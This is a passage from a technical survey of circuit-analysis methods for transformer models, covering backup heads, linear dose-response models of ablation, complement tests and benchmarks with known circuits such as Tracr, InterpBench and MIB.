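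Their method looks for backups by measuring each head twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed. If *S* is the set of primary heads and *u* is a candidate, its score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}),$$

where $z_M$ stands for the logits after ablating the heads in *M*, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in them. In an OR gate with inputs A1 and A2, A2 scores 1 because ablating it matters only after A1 is gone. An irrelevant head scores 0. The two can look identical in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues prove, so a method that examines only the intact model may be unable to tell a backup from a bystander.

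On IOI, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that this was not just an effect of disturbing the model, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage. The rate fell from 94% to 40%, so the method finds backups for these name movers in particular.

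It is natural to describe backups as dormant heads that switch on, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are doing the same thing all along. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carry about half of the effect. The researchers varied the core's signal by a dose λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true and a false statement, and −1 is the opposite value. They propose that the contribution of a later component *r* to the correct verdict follows a straight line:

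$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a positive slope γ is a relay, because its contribution rises with the core's signal. One with a negative slope is a counterweight. Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −1. It contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the core's signal is absent and 2 when it is reversed. An ordinary ablation compares only the first two states, so it would make this component look like a backup that had just switched on, although its response to the core never changed. Gong and colleagues' comparison also uses only two states, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup either.

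Intermediate doses can distinguish them, since a component that switches on at a threshold wouldn't follow a line. Of 81 components that the core can reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fit a line, and all seven were counterweights.

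The argument is convincing for many of these components, but it does not rule out other kinds of repair. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit as well as a line, and three of the ten IOI heads didn't follow a line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M, backup heads contributed more and suppression heads opposed the answer less. When the researchers instead kept the retrieval heads but cut their direct connections to selected later heads, the suppression heads still responded but the backup heads didn't. This suggests that backup heads need some change other than the loss of that direct input.

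The linear model also shows how much a component acts as a relay. Without the core's signal, the component still contributes the amount *own*, so the share that comes from the core is γ/(*own* + γ). With *own* = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, the share is 75%. This share is more informative than a positive slope alone, because a component can respond to the core while getting most of its information elsewhere.

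Any role test based on ablation can account for the response of later components by measuring the ablation's effect twice, once with those components free to respond and once with them held at their clean values. The difference between the two measurements is how much the later components offset or amplify the effect.

### Removing the circuit and testing the rest

The complement test asks whether the model can still do the task after the researcher removes the whole circuit. If it can, the circuit must have missed something that is enough to produce the behavior. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, used this test when they introduced DiscoGP, the mask method that Chen and colleagues later used to search for circuits with little overlap. They set removed parts to zero and measured the accuracy of each circuit and of its complement in GPT-2 small:

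| Method | IOI, circuit | IOI, complement | Agreement, circuit | Agreement, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning heads and MLP blocks | 99.2% | 57.8% | 95.7% | 43.9% |
| Pruning weights | 98.4% | 50.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges | 100% | 57.5% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 100% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 26.0% |

On IOI, the test doesn't distinguish the methods, because every complement scores close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names. ACDC's complement scores as badly as the others, even though its circuit can't do the task either. Removing many edges may break the model, so a low score is weak evidence about the circuit without a comparison with random removals of the same size.

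The complements differ more in the agreement task, where the model chooses between forms such as "themselves" and "herself". Yu and colleagues treat lower accuracy as better. But if the score is a choice between two forms, a complement with 21% accuracy picks the wrong one 79% of the time, so it still contains information about the answer. An accuracy near 50% would be better evidence that nothing relevant remains. DiscoGP also trains its masks to make the complement fail, so its good results on this test are partly due to that training.

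A component can fail the complement test and still have the role attributed to it, if other parts of the model can do the same job. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the gaze heads from reading the image, the vision-language model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens earlier in the prompt had also read the letter. Blocking both routes reduced this to 2.6%. When only the gaze heads and the shape word could read the image, the model was right in 95.1% of cases, which shows that the gaze heads can do the job too.

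### Models with a known circuit

All these tests would be easier to judge in a model whose correct circuit researchers know. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for ordinary transformers. Researchers have tried several substitutes.

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known in advance. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Shi and colleagues tested two compiled circuits, and both met all their standards for an ideal circuit, but that isn't evidence that a discovery method would find one.

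The weights Tracr produces look unlike trained weights. There is also no reason to expect a compiled model to contain backup components or components that serve several tasks. A discovery method could do well on compiled models and still fail on trained ones, where it has to deal with both.

InterpBench makes the problem more realistic by training a new transformer to carry out a compiled program's computation with the same circuit, which gives weights closer to those of a normally trained model. Researchers can then count how many known edges a discovery method returns and how many false ones it adds. But this training enforces a particular circuit instead of rewarding only the output, as ordinary training does, so it probably leaves less room for the redundant routes that complicate IOI. InterpBench also has few models, so *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* added more to train a method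 that finds circuits across models and tasks.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces a benchmark covering four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness across circuit sizes. This measures how well a circuit reproduces the model and does not require a known circuit. Attribution and mask methods did best, but that result is weak evidence about roles, since equally faithful circuits can connect their nodes differently.

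The other part of MIB evaluates methods for finding where a model represents a variable that matters for the task. An entrant proposes a location and a way to read the variable there. The test changes the variable at that location and checks whether the output changes as expected. The known structure is the researcher's description of the task, and the intervention tests whether the model uses that structure. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. This test is closer to a role test because it can show what a node carries, but it doesn't show whether the node computed the variable or received it from elsewhere.

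Researchers train weight-sparse transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that the remaining connections are few enough to read, but the circuits are not known in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), pruning these models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning dense models of similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely impaired performance on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

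The simplicity may come from the training method, because forcing most weights to zero rules out solutions that need many connections. A dense model could reach the same loss by a different computation. Sheng and Fu's dense and sparse models shared almost no hubs apart from the overlap that tie-breaking produced, which is a reason to doubt that roles carry over. Researchers have trained linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. If a change to a supposed relay in the sparse model were translated into the dense model and had the predicted effect there, that would be direct evidence that the role carries over.

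### Scoring roles against a known answer

None of these resources appears to score whether a method correctly identifies relays, hubs or integrators. They measure which edges a method returns, how faithful its circuit is, or where a variable is located. A method could find most of the edges in a compiled circuit but miss the one that makes a node an integrator, and its score would barely fall.

Compiled programs would make roles fairly simple to test. A researcher could write programs with a hub, meaning one step that provides input to many later ones, and programs without one, check by intervention that the compiled models have the intended roles, and run the same discovery method on all of them. Dividing the rate at which the method reports a hub in the first group by the rate in the second would give the likelihood ratio of such a report. Models trained to learn two known rules, like those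 of Bayat Makou and colleagues, could serve the same purpose.

The models would also need backups and alternative routes, since these cause much of the difficulty in ordinary transformers. For example, a researcher could write programs that compute the same value twice and vary how strongly the output depends on each copy. This would show how much redundancy there can be before a method mislabels an integrator as a relay or misses a role.
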